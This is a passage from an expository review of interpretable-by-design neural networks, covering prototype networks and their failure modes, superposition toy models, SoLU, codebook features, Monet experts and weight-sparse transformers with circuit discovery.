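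The outputs change too. The table gives the percentage of birds that each backbone identified with and without the prototype layer.

| Backbone | With prototypes | Without |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 76.1 | 74.6 |
| VGG-19 | 78.0 | 75.1 |
| ResNet-34 | 79.2 | 82.3 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.0 | 81.5 |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.2 | 80.5 |
| DenseNet-161 | 80.1 | 82.2 |

The layer raised the accuracy of both VGG networks and lowered that of the other four by 0.3 to 3.5 percentage points. Adding up the outputs of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8%, but a reader has three times as many prototypes to check.

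### Similar to the network, different to people

A review of these models, *This looks like what?* (2025), gives the usual reasons for calling ProtoPNet interpretable: its head is linear, its decisions rest only on the prototypes, and the prototypes reflect meaningful parts of the data. The architecture guarantees the first two, but whether the prototypes are meaningful is an empirical question.

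Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, tried to make ProtoPNet match things that look nothing alike. They changed the pixels of correctly classified photographs by at most 8/255 of their range, too little for a person to notice, to make a prototype of a bird's head, for example, match the stomach better than the head. They tried this with the five best-matching prototypes for each of 200 photographs, and counted a success if the best match moved for at least one prototype. They succeeded on 99.5% of the photographs with a ResNet-18 backbone and 93.0% with ResNet-34.

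Ordinary networks are also vulnerable to changes designed to fool them, so we learn little from this result about everyday photographs. A second experiment by Hoffmann and colleagues is more worrying because it involves no attacker. They applied strong JPEG compression to the training images of 100 of the 200 species, as might happen if the photographs came from two sources. Compression leaves artefacts that people barely notice. On test images with the same pattern of compression, accuracy was between 80% and 82%, slightly higher than for networks trained on the original photographs. On uncompressed test images, it fell to between 45% and 50%. The two test sets differ only in the images of the 100 species that had been compressed, so accuracy on those species must have dropped by roughly 63 to 72 points.

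The networks had learned to use compression artefacts, but the explanations showed only a head next to a similar head. When the researchers removed the compression, the similarity score fell sharply. A person who approved the match because the heads looked alike would have misunderstood why the network scored it so highly.

### What people can do with the explanations

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested whether such explanations help people judge predictions. Each study had 50 participants recruited online, most of whom knew little about machine learning. In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and decided whether the prediction was correct. With ProtoPNet, they accepted 73.2% of the correct predictions but also 53.6% of the wrong ones.

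In the other task, participants saw explanations for four possible species, without the names, and had to pick the correct one. They picked correctly 54.5% of the time with ProtoPNet and 71.2% with Grad-CAM, which draws a heat map of the regions important to an ordinary network. Chance was 25%. The network built to be readable was therefore less useful in this task than an ordinary network explained afterwards. However, participants also accepted more of the wrong predictions with Grad-CAM (67.2%).

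Participants also rated how similar the matched patches looked. For ProtoTree, a related design that arranges prototypes in a decision tree, their ratings correlated with the model's scores at only 0.06. For ProtoPNet, Kim and colleagues found no significant correlation, but their p-values imply they compared only about ten data points, too few to rule out a moderate relationship. They also simplified the explanations by leaving out the scores and weights, and the participants were not bird experts. The studies show that untrained people struggle to judge these matches. An ornithologist might do better but would still miss compression artefacts.

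### Which pixels caused the match

To show where a match occurred, ProtoPNet enlarges its 7 × 7 map of scores to the size of the image and draws a box around the pixels with the highest values. This treats each cell of the map as if it depended only on the pixels beneath it. But each layer of a deep network combines neighbouring cells, so by the last layer a single cell can depend on the entire image.

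Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*, tested whether the boxes show the pixels that caused a match. Removing those pixels should lower the similarity score, so they deleted up to 2% of each image, starting with the pixels ranked most important. They compared the built-in visualisation with methods that trace the score back through the layers, and the tracing methods found the responsible pixels more reliably on photographs of birds and cars. In an example from *Sanity checks for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (2023), deleting the pixels chosen by the built-in method had little or no effect on the score, while deleting only 0.3% of the image, chosen by a tracing method, lowered it.

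The misplaced boxes can make a network look worse than it is. Some highlighted tree branches when the match also depended on the bird, which wrongly suggested that the network relied on the background. Boxes can also hide a real reliance on the background.

Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, changed only pixels outside the box. In one of their examples, this lowered the score inside the box by 75%, though the score would have stayed the same if the box contained everything that mattered. They chose the changes to lower the score as much as possible, so the test measures how much pixels outside the box can affect a match, whereas deletion measures which pixels matter in the original photograph. All four prototype designs they tested were affected, TesNet the least. Their follow-up experiments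 suggest that this is because TesNet measures similarity by projecting patches onto prototypes instead of by distance.

Even a correctly placed box does not show whether colour, shape or texture caused the match. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) tests this by altering one such property at a time and measuring how the similarity score changes.

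### Repairs and their price

Hoffmann and colleagues included perturbed images in training, the standard defence against small perturbations. The share of photographs on which they could move a match fell from 99.5% to 34.0% with ResNet-18 and from 93.0% to 27.0% with ResNet-34. Accuracy also fell, from 75.8% to 56.3% with ResNet-18 and from 79.6% to 58.8% with ResNet-34.

Reducing the compression problem lowered accuracy much less. When the researchers compressed a random half of all training images, so that compression no longer predicted the species, accuracy on uncompressed images was between 76% and 78%, within two points of normal training. The similarity scores became more stable, though some erratic changes remained. But the designer has to know about the artefact to make this fix, and prototypes are supposed to help people discover such problems.

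To address misplaced boxes, Sacha and colleagues passed each training image through the network twice, hiding everything outside the highlighted region the second time, and penalised any difference between the two score maps. They also hid random rectangles in the training images. This made the explanations more stable in all four designs but lengthened training by about 40%. *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (2023) proposes changing the network's architecture to limit how much of the image each cell can depend on. The region has to be small enough to show a single part but large enough to keep the network accurate.

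*Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* (Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues, 2026) combines prototypes with a concept bottleneck. A separate model first cuts the image into parts. An encoder then turns each part into a vector and finds the most similar prototype, and the part takes on that prototype's concepts, such as "blue" and "cube". The head receives only these yes-or-no values, which avoids the leakage that graded values allow. A person can inspect the whole system as a table with a picture and a list of concepts for each prototype.

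Two steps connect the pictures to the network's computation. The network decodes each prototype vector into an image, re-encodes that image, and uses only the re-encoded vector, so a prototype can't contain anything missing from its picture. Halfway through training, the network replaces each picture with the closest real image part.

This reduced accuracy only slightly. The model identified 63.4% of the birds, against 63.6% for a concept bottleneck and 64.5% for an ordinary network. On photographs of celebrities' faces, its concept accuracy was 78.5%, against 81.3% for the concept bottleneck. People can also correct the model's errors by editing the table. Colamonaco and colleagues trained the model on pairs of coloured digits with some wrong concept labels, which produced prototypes such as a picture of one digit labelled as another. Deleting the wrong prototypes raised concept accuracy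 from 92.9% to 96.9%, and relabelling them raised it from 92.8% to 97.8%.

Cutting out the parts solves much of the box problem, because the encoder never receives the hidden pixels. On the bird photographs, however, Colamonaco and colleagues used the entire image as a single part, so the model doesn't show which part of the bird mattered. The compression problem may also remain, because a picture can contain artefacts that people overlook but the encoder uses, and re-encoding the picture would preserve them. The table defines "blue" as "looks like one of these pictures", but that likeness still depends on the encoder.

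### A prototype layer in a language model

Ley, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype Language Models*, built PRISM, a family of transformers with a prototype layer at the output. A language model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, by multiplying its final hidden vector *z* by a matrix *W*, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. PRISM compares *z* with thousands of prototype vectors by cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two vectors. It keeps the few highest positive similarities *a*ᵢ and uses them as weights on the corresponding prototypes *p*ᵢ. Whatever the weighted prototypes miss goes into a residual *r*, so the output is

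*Wz* = Σ *a*ᵢ*Wp*ᵢ + *Wr*

Each term *a*ᵢ*Wp*ᵢ shows which tokens a prototype favours. In one example, the text "The Riverwalk in San" activates a prototype that favours "Francisco", "Diego" and "Antonio".

By this equation, the total is always *Wz*, which is what an ordinary model would compute from the same hidden vector. The layer only divides this output into parts, so deleting every prototype from the trained model would leave its predictions unchanged. Any effect on learning must come from the additional losses. One penalises a large residual, and two clustering losses pull each prototype toward its nearest hidden vector and each hidden vector toward its nearest prototype. Unlike ProtoPNet, PRISM does not project its prototypes onto real examples. Ley and colleagues treat them as cluster centres because the same context can have many possible next words.

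In a model with 124 million parameters, trained on simple children's stories, the clustering losses raised the average cosine similarity between prototypes and their nearest hidden vectors from 0.18 to 0.99. Prediction loss rose only from 1.244 to 1.251. When Ley and colleagues fitted prototypes to a finished dense model, training only the output layers, the similarity reached at most 0.47. Rotation does not change cosine similarity, so rotating the dense model's hidden vectors would not have closed this gap. Training with prototypes from the start had produced a different arrangement of hidden vectors.

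How far this change extends into the network is less clear. At layer 10 of 12 in PRISM, the similarity between two hidden vectors already predicted whether they would share prototypes, with a score of 0.72 compared with 0.30 for the dense model. But the test used PRISM's own prototype assignments for both models, which favours PRISM. Ley and colleagues acknowledge that prototypes at the output show only the last step of the computation, not how the earlier layers arrived at *z*.

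Most of the output passes through the prototypes. Removing them from the small model raised its loss by 8.08, while removing the residual raised it by 0.64. But 0.64 is about half of the original loss, so a reader who ignores the residual misses something important.

At larger scale, the gap between PRISM and dense models varied. After training on 10 billion tokens of educational web text, PRISM's average score on seven standard tests was 1.3 to 2.1 points lower than that of dense models with 124 to 760 million parameters. At 1.6 billion parameters the two were level, but that run used a different number of prototypes, so it doesn't show that the gap shrinks with size. When trained on a second collection of text, the largest PRISM model scored 47.3% and the dense model scored 49.7%. PRISM needed 50 billion tokens to match the score the dense model reached with 10 billion.

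Ley and colleagues also used the prototypes to control what the model writes. They found 86 prototypes, out of 16,384, that favoured sexual vocabulary, and they suppressed these during generation. Another language model rated the sexual content of 50,000 pairs of texts on a scale from 0 to 2. The average rating fell from 0.67 to 0.15, and the rated quality of the text hardly changed. The method subtracts five times each prototype's contribution, which pushes the model away from those words instead of just removing the prototype's support for them. The result therefore shows that the prototypes are useful controls, but not that they were the main cause of the content.

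A language model named the prototypes using their favoured tokens and nearest training contexts. Examples such as "currency completion" and "water bodies" are easy to recognise, but they are a selection. PRISM has also not had a test like the compression experiment.

In ProtoPNet, the image can affect the output only through the similarity scores. PRISM's losses encourage the same dependence, but the image can also affect the output through its residual. Neither design requires the similarities to be ones people would recognise, because the clustering losses measure only how close the vectors are. The vectors for two wings can be close because of the wings' stripes or because of how the image files were saved, and the explanation would show the same two wings in either case.

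## Sparse activations, codebooks and the return of mixed features

Concept and prototype layers usually sit near a network's output and do little to make the earlier units readable. Activation sparsity and codebooks constrain the hidden activations directly. Researchers using these methods don't specify concepts in advance, but hope that each unit or codebook entry will come to represent one thing. Small networks with known features show why this is difficult.

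### Five features in two dimensions

In their toy models of superposition, Elhage and colleagues trained networks to compress *n* features into a hidden layer of *m* numbers, with *m* smaller than *n*, and recover them. Each feature *x*ᵢ is zero with probability *S*, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network computes *h* = *Wx* and then *x*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*). Column *i* of *W* is the direction that stores feature *i*. The loss is the sum of *I*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ)², where the importance *I*ᵢ weights errors on feature *i*.

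If a network has two hidden dimensions for five features that are always active, it stores the two most important features at right angles and drops the other three. As features become rarer, such networks store more of them, at first in pairs that point in opposite directions. When all five are equally important and each is active 5% of the time, their directions form a regular pentagon.

Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72° apart and overlap by 0.31, while non-neighbouring directions are 144° apart and overlap by −0.81. A feature with the value 1 therefore adds 0.31 to the recovered values of its two neighbours and −0.81 to those of the other two. The ReLU removes the negative errors, and the network learns a slightly negative *b* that reduces the positive ones. Most of the remaining error occurs when several features are active at once.

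The simplest case has two features and one dimension. The network can drop the second feature or store the two in opposite directions, so that *h* = *x*₁ − *x*₂. If it stores both and *b* is zero, it reconstructs the inputs (0.8, 0) and (0, 0.5) exactly, but (0.8, 0.5) gives *h* = 0.3 and is reconstructed as (0.3, 0). Let *p* = 1 − *S* be the probability that a feature is active. Dropping the second feature gives an average loss of *I*₂*p*/3, because the mean square of a random value between 0 and 1 is 1/3. Storing both causes errors only when both are active, which has probability *p*². Each output is then wrong by the smaller of the two values, whose mean square is 1/6, so the average loss is (*I*₁ + *I*₂)*p*²/6.

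For equally important features that are active 5% of the time, sharing the dimension makes the loss 20 times smaller. If the second feature is a tenth as important as the first, sharing lowers the loss only when each feature is active less than about 18% of the time. Elhage and colleagues found the same dependence on rarity and importance in trained networks, with sharp boundaries between dropping a feature, having it share a dimension and giving it a dimension of its own.

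### The price of one feature per unit

These hidden layers have no privileged axes, so Elhage and colleagues also trained networks with a ReLU on the hidden layer to output the absolute value of each feature. Since |*x*| = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*), an exact solution needs two units per feature, so a layer of 40 units can handle only 20 of the experiment's 100 features exactly. Each unit responded to one feature when features were common, but when they were rare, the network shared units between features and approximated more absolute values than it could compute exactly. Many shared units had a large weight for one feature and small weights for one or two others, so they look monosemantic to anyone who examines only their strongest activations.

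In the toy models, penalizing the size of the hidden activations removes superposition but raises the loss, because the network drops features below some threshold of importance. In a language model, many of the features at risk would be rare, such as one representing a person whose name appears less than once in a million tokens. A model forced to give every feature its own unit might be easy to interpret and perform almost normally on common text, but store less information about rare subjects.

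Elhage and colleagues expect that superposition can be reduced somewhat with little effect on performance, because having slightly less superposition than the network learns barely changes the loss. Superposition also has a drawback. In the toy models, vulnerability to small, deliberately harmful changes to the input more than tripled as superposition formed.

### An activation function that makes units compete

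Three months before the toy models, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, had tried to reduce polysemanticity in full-sized language models by changing one function. In the usual transformer, each hidden unit of an MLP (the block of ordinary layers that follows attention) applies GeLU, which multiplies the unit's input by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on that input alone. The replacement, SoLU, makes the multiplier depend on all the units in the layer:

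SoLU(*x*) = *x* · softmax(*x*)

The softmax gives unit *i* the share e^*x*ᵢ / Σⱼ e^*x*ⱼ, so a few large inputs take nearly everything.

| Input | After SoLU |
|---|---|
| (4, 1, 4, 1) | (1.91, 0.02, 1.91, 0.02) |
| (4, 0, 0, 0) | (3.79, 0, 0, 0) |
| (2, 2, 2, 2) | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) |

In the first row, the large inputs start at four times the size of the small ones and end at 80 times. The other two inputs are vectors of the same length, but the one on a single unit keeps 95% of its length and the one spread over four units keeps 25%. This favors putting a feature on one unit when it needs to have a large effect.

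On its own, SoLU made models perform like ordinary ones 30% to 50% smaller, and the drop was greater in larger models. Adding a LayerNorm step after SoLU removed this drop. In models of up to 64 layers and about 50 billion parameters, the loss then stayed within roughly 0.01 nats of the ordinary model's, out of a total of 1.6 to 3. (A nat is the unit of loss when it is calculated with natural logarithms.) However, SoLU models seemed better at arithmetic and worse at a trivia test.

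To measure readability, some of the researchers rated 60 neurons from each model without knowing which model each neuron came from. They spent a minute or two looking at about 20 text snippets that activated a neuron strongly, and marked it as interpretable if one rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models of 1 to 40 layers, the share of interpretable neurons rose from about 35% to about 60%. In the 64-layer model it rose only from 33% to 42%, a difference of about five neurons, which could easily be chance. Elhage and colleagues suggest that larger models may represent subtler concepts that take longer to recognise, but they did not test this.

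LayerNorm also undoes part of what SoLU does. It subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, so scaling a vector down doesn't change the output. SoLU turns (4, 0, 4, 0) into (1.96, 0, 1.96, 0), and (1, 0, 1, 0) into (0.37, 0, 0.37, 0). LayerNorm turns both into (1, −1, 1, −1). A weak pattern spread over many units therefore returns to full strength unless another unit is strongly active.

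The sum in the softmax's denominator scales every unit equally, so LayerNorm cancels it. Elhage and colleagues point out that a network using *x*·eˣ instead would give the same outputs after LayerNorm. Some of the tidiness the raters found may therefore come from looking at the units before the LayerNorm. The exponential still changes the network, because it amplifies large inputs much more than small ones. An ordinary 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but no SoLU scored about halfway between the other two, so the rise in the ratings does not come from SoLU alone.

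One of the researchers then sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right". Weak activations were much more likely to come from unrelated text after the LayerNorm than before it. This was an informal, unblinded check of one neuron, but the result is what one would expect if the mixed features had moved into small activations. The team later added a note that it had lost confidence in ratings based on strong activations, especially when a design aims to make those activations look clean. The shared units in the toy models show how such a design could rate well without removing superposition.

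### Replacing activations with codes

SoLU lets small activations through. Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023), in *Codebook Features*, avoid this by making the hidden state discrete. The network uses cosine similarity to compare an activation *a* with every vector, called a code, in a codebook. It then replaces *a* with the sum of the *k* most similar codes.

Suppose the codes are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), *k* is 2, and *a* = (3, 1). The similarities are 0.95, 0.32 and 0.89, so the network passes on (1, 0) + (1, 1) = (2, 1). It would pass on the same vector for *a* = (30, 10) or (0.3, 0.1), because the choice of codes depends only on the direction of *a*. A code is either on or off, so there are no weak activations that could carry hidden information.

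The bottleneck is tight. Choosing 8 codes from 10,000 conveys at most 91 bits, while one attention head in the larger of the two language models outputs 64 numbers, which hold 1,024 bits at 16-bit precision. But the codebooks are applied to the outputs of attention heads or MLPs before they join the residual stream, which stays continuous. In the models with codebooks only on attention, the MLPs stay continuous too.

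Tamkin and colleagues insert the codebooks into a trained model and finetune everything on the original loss plus a term that keeps the chosen codes close to the activation they replace. On Wikipedia text, the 410-million-parameter model predicted about 46% of tokens correctly when all its weights could adapt, and 31% when only the codebooks could. If codebooks only relabelled what the model already represented, training them alone should have worked nearly as well. The settings were not tuned separately for each version, but the gap is large, and it suggests that the rest of the network had to change to work with the codes.

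The clearest evidence that codes can separate mixed features comes from an artificial task. A small transformer learns to continue the sequence of digits produced by a machine that moves among 100 numbered states, each with ten possible successors. Each MLP layer has 128 neurons, fewer than the total number of states and state-digit combinations the model must track. With one code active per codebook, individual codes identified states with 97.1% precision, compared with 70.5% for the best neuron at the same recall (the share of true cases found). Replacing one state's codes with another's across the MLP layers shifted the model's predictions almost entirely to those for the other state.

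The one-code model was also the least capable model that Tamkin and colleagues trained on the task. It predicted the next digit with 45.3% accuracy, about one percentage point below the ordinary model, but the machine allows only 63.7% of the moves it generated, compared with 96.8% for the ordinary model. With 128 codes active at once, the figure was 95.8%. The precision figures were measured on the one-code model, so they do not show how readable the codes are in the 128-code model, which performs well.

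The table gives the loss of the larger language model on Wikipedia text, next to two ordinary models finetuned on the same text.

| Model | Loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary, 410 million parameters | 2.41 |
| Codebooks on attention, 64 codes | 2.55 |
| Codebooks on MLPs, 16 groups of 64 codes | 2.57 |
| Ordinary, 160 million parameters | 2.72 |
| Codebooks on attention, 8 codes | 2.74 |
| Codebooks on MLPs, 100 codes | 3.03 |

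With 8 codes per head, the bottleneck hurt performance about as much as shrinking the model to 160 million parameters. The effect was smaller in a one-layer model of 21 million parameters trained on children's stories, whose loss rose from 1.57 to 1.66. In their survey of readable language models, Gao and colleagues list how codebooks behave at larger scales as an open question.

In the language models, codes were over 30% more precise on average than the best single neuron at detecting simple patterns such as years that begin with 2. This comparison favors codes, because Tamkin and colleagues chose the patterns after finding codes that seemed to match them. Codes also steer the model's output. In the 8-code model, forcing on eight football codes raised the share of generated texts about football from 7.5% to 95%.

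When several codes are active at once, their combinations can bring back mixed meanings. A comment on *Interpretable by Construction*, a LessWrong forum post about related designs, gives an example with two units. The first alone means "dog", the second alone means "cat", and both together mean "bird". A reader who studies each unit separately will find that text about birds activates both, and may take it for noise. The training loss rewards such combinations because they fit more features into the same number of units. Raising *k* restores accuracy but also gives the network more combinations to use.

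### A quarter of a million small experts

Dense models run every neuron on every token, so giving each rare feature its own neuron wastes computation. A mixture-of-experts model divides each layer into subnetworks called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. Elhage and colleagues predicted that such models would have less superposition, because the model can split a polysemantic neuron into several specialised ones with little extra computation when most of those neurons stay off.

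Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, found evidence for this prediction by testing how many neurons a simple classifier needs to detect a concept. In experts, one neuron often worked nearly as well as many, while single neurons in dense models did much worse. The gap widened as routing became sparser. A neuron that detects a concept well may still respond to other things outside the test data. The result is notable because most designers adopt experts for efficiency. Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, instead designed a mixture-of-experts model for readability, reasoning that wide networks with sparse activations are more likely to capture interpretable factors.

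Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *Monet*, took the number of experts to 262,144 per layer. Storing that many separate networks would need far too much memory, so Monet assembles them from halves. One version has 512 bottom halves *U*ᵢ and 512 top halves *V*ⱼ, and expert (*i*, *j*) computes

*E*ᵢⱼ(*x*) = *V*ⱼσ(*U*ᵢ*x*)

where σ is the activation function and the formula leaves out constant offsets. The router scores the two sets of halves separately, keeps the best of each, and weights each expert by the product of its halves' scores. One added loss spreads work evenly over the halves, and another rewards the router for choosing confidently. A second version splits experts into left and right halves and is usually more accurate.

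The count of 262,144 experts overstates how many things the layer can learn independently. All 512 experts that share a bottom half compute the same hidden values from the input and differ only in what they output. Each layer has 1,024 separately learned parts, which it can pair in 512 × 512 ways.

Park and colleagues trained Monet models of 850 million, 1.4 billion and 4.1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, along with slightly smaller dense models on the same data. On eight standard tests, the more accurate version of Monet averaged 0.6 to 1.0 percentage points below the dense models. With five worked examples in each prompt, the gap was 0.7 to 1.7 points, and widest for the largest models.

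As evidence of readability, Park and colleagues show experts that respond to US states or to chemical formulas. Another responds to the "Bay" in "Bay Area", and a fourth to the "Bay" in "Bayesian". However, seven of the ten strongest activations listed for the "Bay Area" expert fall on the word "Water", in names such as "San Diego County Water Authority". The expert may respond to regional bodies in general or mix two features, so even an example chosen to show readability can be hard to label.

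Deleting groups of experts gives stronger evidence. Deleting those that specialise in Python lowered a code model's success rate by 30.6 points on Python problems and by an average of 1.1 points on five other languages. Deleting the 4.1% of experts most associated with toxic text reduced the probability of a toxic continuation from 0.93 to 0.77 on prompts that invite one, with no loss on the standard tests.

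On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, removing the experts for one subject lowered accuracy in that subject by 0.4 to 5.5 points and usually changed other subjects by less than 2 points. But models of this size score only about 35% on the exam, where guessing gives 25%, so there was little knowledge to remove. A similar deletion in a dense model did more damage to other subjects, but this may be partly because it removed about 6% of neurons per subject, compared with 2.2% of Monet's experts.

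These tests show that groups of experts specialise, but not that each expert has one meaning. *Interpretable by Construction*, which builds on Monet, also distinguishes knowing what an expert tends to fire on from knowing what it computes. It has not yet shown monosemantic units in its own models, which all have fewer than a billion parameters.

### Readable features, unreadable connections

Even if every unit had one meaning, a reader would also need to know which units affect which others to follow a computation, and superposition can obscure this too. If one layer writes five features into the residual stream along the pentagon's directions, and a later unit reads one of those directions, the unit also receives 0.31 of each neighbouring feature. The network's weights then seem to connect the unit to features that are irrelevant to its task.

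Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, measured such connections in an ordinary one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. They replaced its MLP with a transcoder, a sparse substitute trained to reproduce the MLP's outputs, which has 4,096 mostly readable features. They then multiplied the model's matrices together to get virtual weights, which give the direct effect of every token, position and feature on every other part. There are about 331 million virtual weights, because thousands of parts communicate through a residual stream of only 256 dimensions.

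The main example is the word ACETYLCHOLINE, where the model has to predict "E" after "IN". The largest direct virtual weight from "IN" to any output token is to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Both ends of this connection are tokens, so an imperfect set of features cannot explain the weight. It is a by-product of packing 4,096 tokens into 256 dimensions, and it does little harm to the model's predictions because other paths outweigh it.

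Turner and colleagues scored virtual weights by what removing each one does. A weight's effectiveness estimates how far the output probabilities move, and its helpfulness is how much the loss rises. Interference weights are those that do nothing or do harm. Size was a poor guide to helpfulness, since helpful and harmful weights occurred at every size, but the most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful.

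Removing the least effective 70% of virtual weights raised the loss by only 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. That still leaves about 50 million connections, 17 times the number of parameters in the original model. Cutting the virtual weights to about the original number of parameters badly hurt performance. In a random sample, nearly half the virtual weights were helpful on average, though most of the help came from a small share of them. Turner and colleagues conclude that deleting interference will not be enough to make the model readable in these coordinates, and that a better set of features might need fewer connections.

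They studied an ordinary network, but the same problem can arise with SoLU, codebooks and Monet. Each constrains which units or codes are active, then sends the results through a residual stream with far fewer dimensions than there are features. None of them limits the number of connections, as setting most weights to zero would. A codebook model can have clean codes for "football" and "dragon" and still have a large virtual weight between them that does nothing.

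## Training transformers with mostly zero weights

A designer has to constrain a network's weights to limit its connections. In 2025, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models in which almost every weight is exactly zero. In an ordinary network, each neuron connects to thousands of others. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), proposes that a network with many more neurons but only a few dozen connections for each might be easier to follow.

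### Keeping one weight in a thousand

The models are transformers similar to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Most have eight layers and a residual stream of 2,048 numbers, called channels. All the models learned from Python code generated by larger OpenAI models.

At each training step, a standard optimiser adjusts every weight. In each weight matrix, the method then keeps a fixed number of weights with the largest absolute values and sets the rest to zero. If a matrix keeps two of its four weights and the update produces (0.9, −0.5, 0.3, 0.1), the result is (0.9, −0.5, 0, 0). The optimiser still computes gradients for the zeroed weights, so they can become nonzero again. But they restart from zero at every step, so a single update has to raise a weight's absolute value above the smallest one kept, here 0.5.

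This makes it hard for a very sparse network to learn better connections, which may be why it helps to start dense. Gao and colleagues steadily reduce the number of weights allowed to be nonzero over the first half of training, or the first 80% for their largest and sparsest models. The sparsest models end with about 1 nonzero weight in 1,000. As the number of nonzero weights, *L*₀, falls, the optimiser's step size grows in proportion to 1/√*L*₀, so a thousandfold cut multiplies it by about 32. Without this adjustment, the gradual schedule brought no benefit.

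The models also have mild activation sparsity. Wherever an attention or MLP block reads from the residual stream, computes something or writes back, only the largest quarter of the values pass through. The residual stream can stay dense. This much activation sparsity gave smaller circuits for the same capability, but more of it worsened the trade-off between circuit size and capability.

The models use RMSNorm, which only rescales, because LayerNorm's subtraction of the mean would turn zeros into other numbers. They also have one dense table that predicts the next token from the current token alone. The vocabulary has 2,048 tokens, so the table has about 4.2 million entries, each easy to read because it concerns a single pair of tokens. With this table, the sparse weights don't have to store common pairs.

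### Why spreading a concept becomes expensive

Suppose one neuron detects a concept and three later neurons use it. If the concept has its own channel in the residual stream, writing it takes one nonzero weight and reading it takes three. If the network spreads the concept over ten channels, it needs 40 nonzero weights instead of four. A dense network has those weights anyway, but a sparse network has a limited number, so using an extra 36 leaves fewer for learning other things.

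The same limit on nonzero weights removes most of the freedom to rotate the residual stream. Turning two channels by 45° changes a neuron's incoming weights from (1, 0) to about (0.71, 0.71), which doubles the number of nonzero weights and puts a sparse model over its limit. Reordering the channels is still possible because it adds no nonzero weights. Weight sparsity therefore makes individual channels special, much as ReLU does for the units of a hidden layer. A designer can also widen the network without raising the limit, which gives concepts more channels to occupy.

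A member of the team argues in the forum post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* that zeroing weights is a very direct way to be certain that interactions are sparse and free of interference weights. That certainty depends on treating each neuron and channel as one feature. If a channel carries two features, a neuron that needs only one of them receives both through the same weight.

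There is some evidence that weight sparsity also separates features. As Gao and colleagues made the weights sparser, activity in the residual stream became more concentrated in occasional large values, although the method does not require this.

### Finding a circuit with on/off masks

To measure how readable the models were, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which a model chooses between two ways of continuing a piece of Python. In one task, the model must write `.add` after a variable's name if the variable is a set and `+=` if it is a string. The examples differ only in the earlier line that created the variable.

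For each task, the researchers searched for the smallest circuit that could still perform it. A circuit consists of nodes and edges. A node is a neuron, a channel inside an attention head, or a point at which a block reads from or writes to the residual stream. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. For example, one neuron that reads from one channel and writes to one channel makes a circuit of three nodes and two edges.

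The search gives each node a number τ between −1 and 1. If τ is positive, the node stays on and works normally. If τ is negative, the search fixes the node's activation at its average over the pretraining data. Training adjusts only the τ values, not the model's weights, to minimise the task loss plus a penalty for every node that stays on. The same nodes are on for every prompt and token position, so a circuit describes the whole task rather than one example of it, as Gao and colleagues stress.

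An on/off switch has no useful gradient, because changing τ from −0.10 to −0.09 leaves the node off and the loss unchanged. The search therefore uses a straight-through gradient. It runs the model with the hard switch but calculates the gradient as if the switch were a smooth S-shaped curve. At τ = −0.1, the standard curve of this kind has a slope of about 0.25, so the search can move τ upwards when turning the node on would lower the loss.

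The target loss is usually 0.15, which means giving the correct token a probability of about 86%. After training the masks, the researchers adjust the number of nodes until the circuit just reaches this target. They also rescale and shift the circuit's final outputs, though they are not sure this is justified. The search has many settings, so they retune them for every model and task, using 256 runs each time.

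Nodes are replaced with their averages to avoid a problem with activation patching, a common alternative that swaps in activations from a matching prompt with the other answer. In the task with sets and strings, the two prompts in a pair share the same variable name, so patching would miss the nodes that carry the name, even though the model needs them to find the right variable. Early experiments with patching gave better scores but less satisfying circuits.

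### Sixteen times smaller

The sparse model that Gao and colleagues tested needed far more computation than a dense model of similar pretraining loss. Averaged over the tasks, its circuits had about one-sixteenth as many edges as the dense model's at every target loss the researchers set.

The circuits also passed the ablation tests of sufficiency and necessity. The necessity test is the more independent check because the search selects circuits for sufficiency.

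Counting edges favours sparse models. If ten nodes feed ten others, a dense model has 100 edges between them, while a sparse one may have only a few, even if both need the same 20 nodes. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) found a case where this effect accounts for the whole difference in circuit size. Zhang removed 70% or 90% of the weights from a trained image transformer, then trained it further to recover its accuracy. The circuits for recognising a class then contained about a third and a ninth as many weights as before, respectively, but slightly more nodes. Circuits in the original network used 15.0% of its nodes on average, and those in the pruned networks used 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points more. Zhang compared circuits that reproduced their own network's decisions equally well, so greater accuracy does not explain the extra nodes in the pruned networks' circuits.

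Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the experiment with models trained on simple English stories and measured circuit size in nodes instead of edges. At the same task loss, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model on two tasks that involved matching pronouns to names. On a third task, choosing between a full stop and a question mark, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model, and the difference was smaller. The sparse models' advantage is therefore not just a result of counting edges, but it was weakest on the only task that used real sentences instead of a template. Drori also doubts that the circuits are faithful to the models' computation.

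Two differences could explain the contrast with Zhang's networks. Those networks kept at least 10% of their weights, and they lost the rest only after training had determined how they arranged their concepts.

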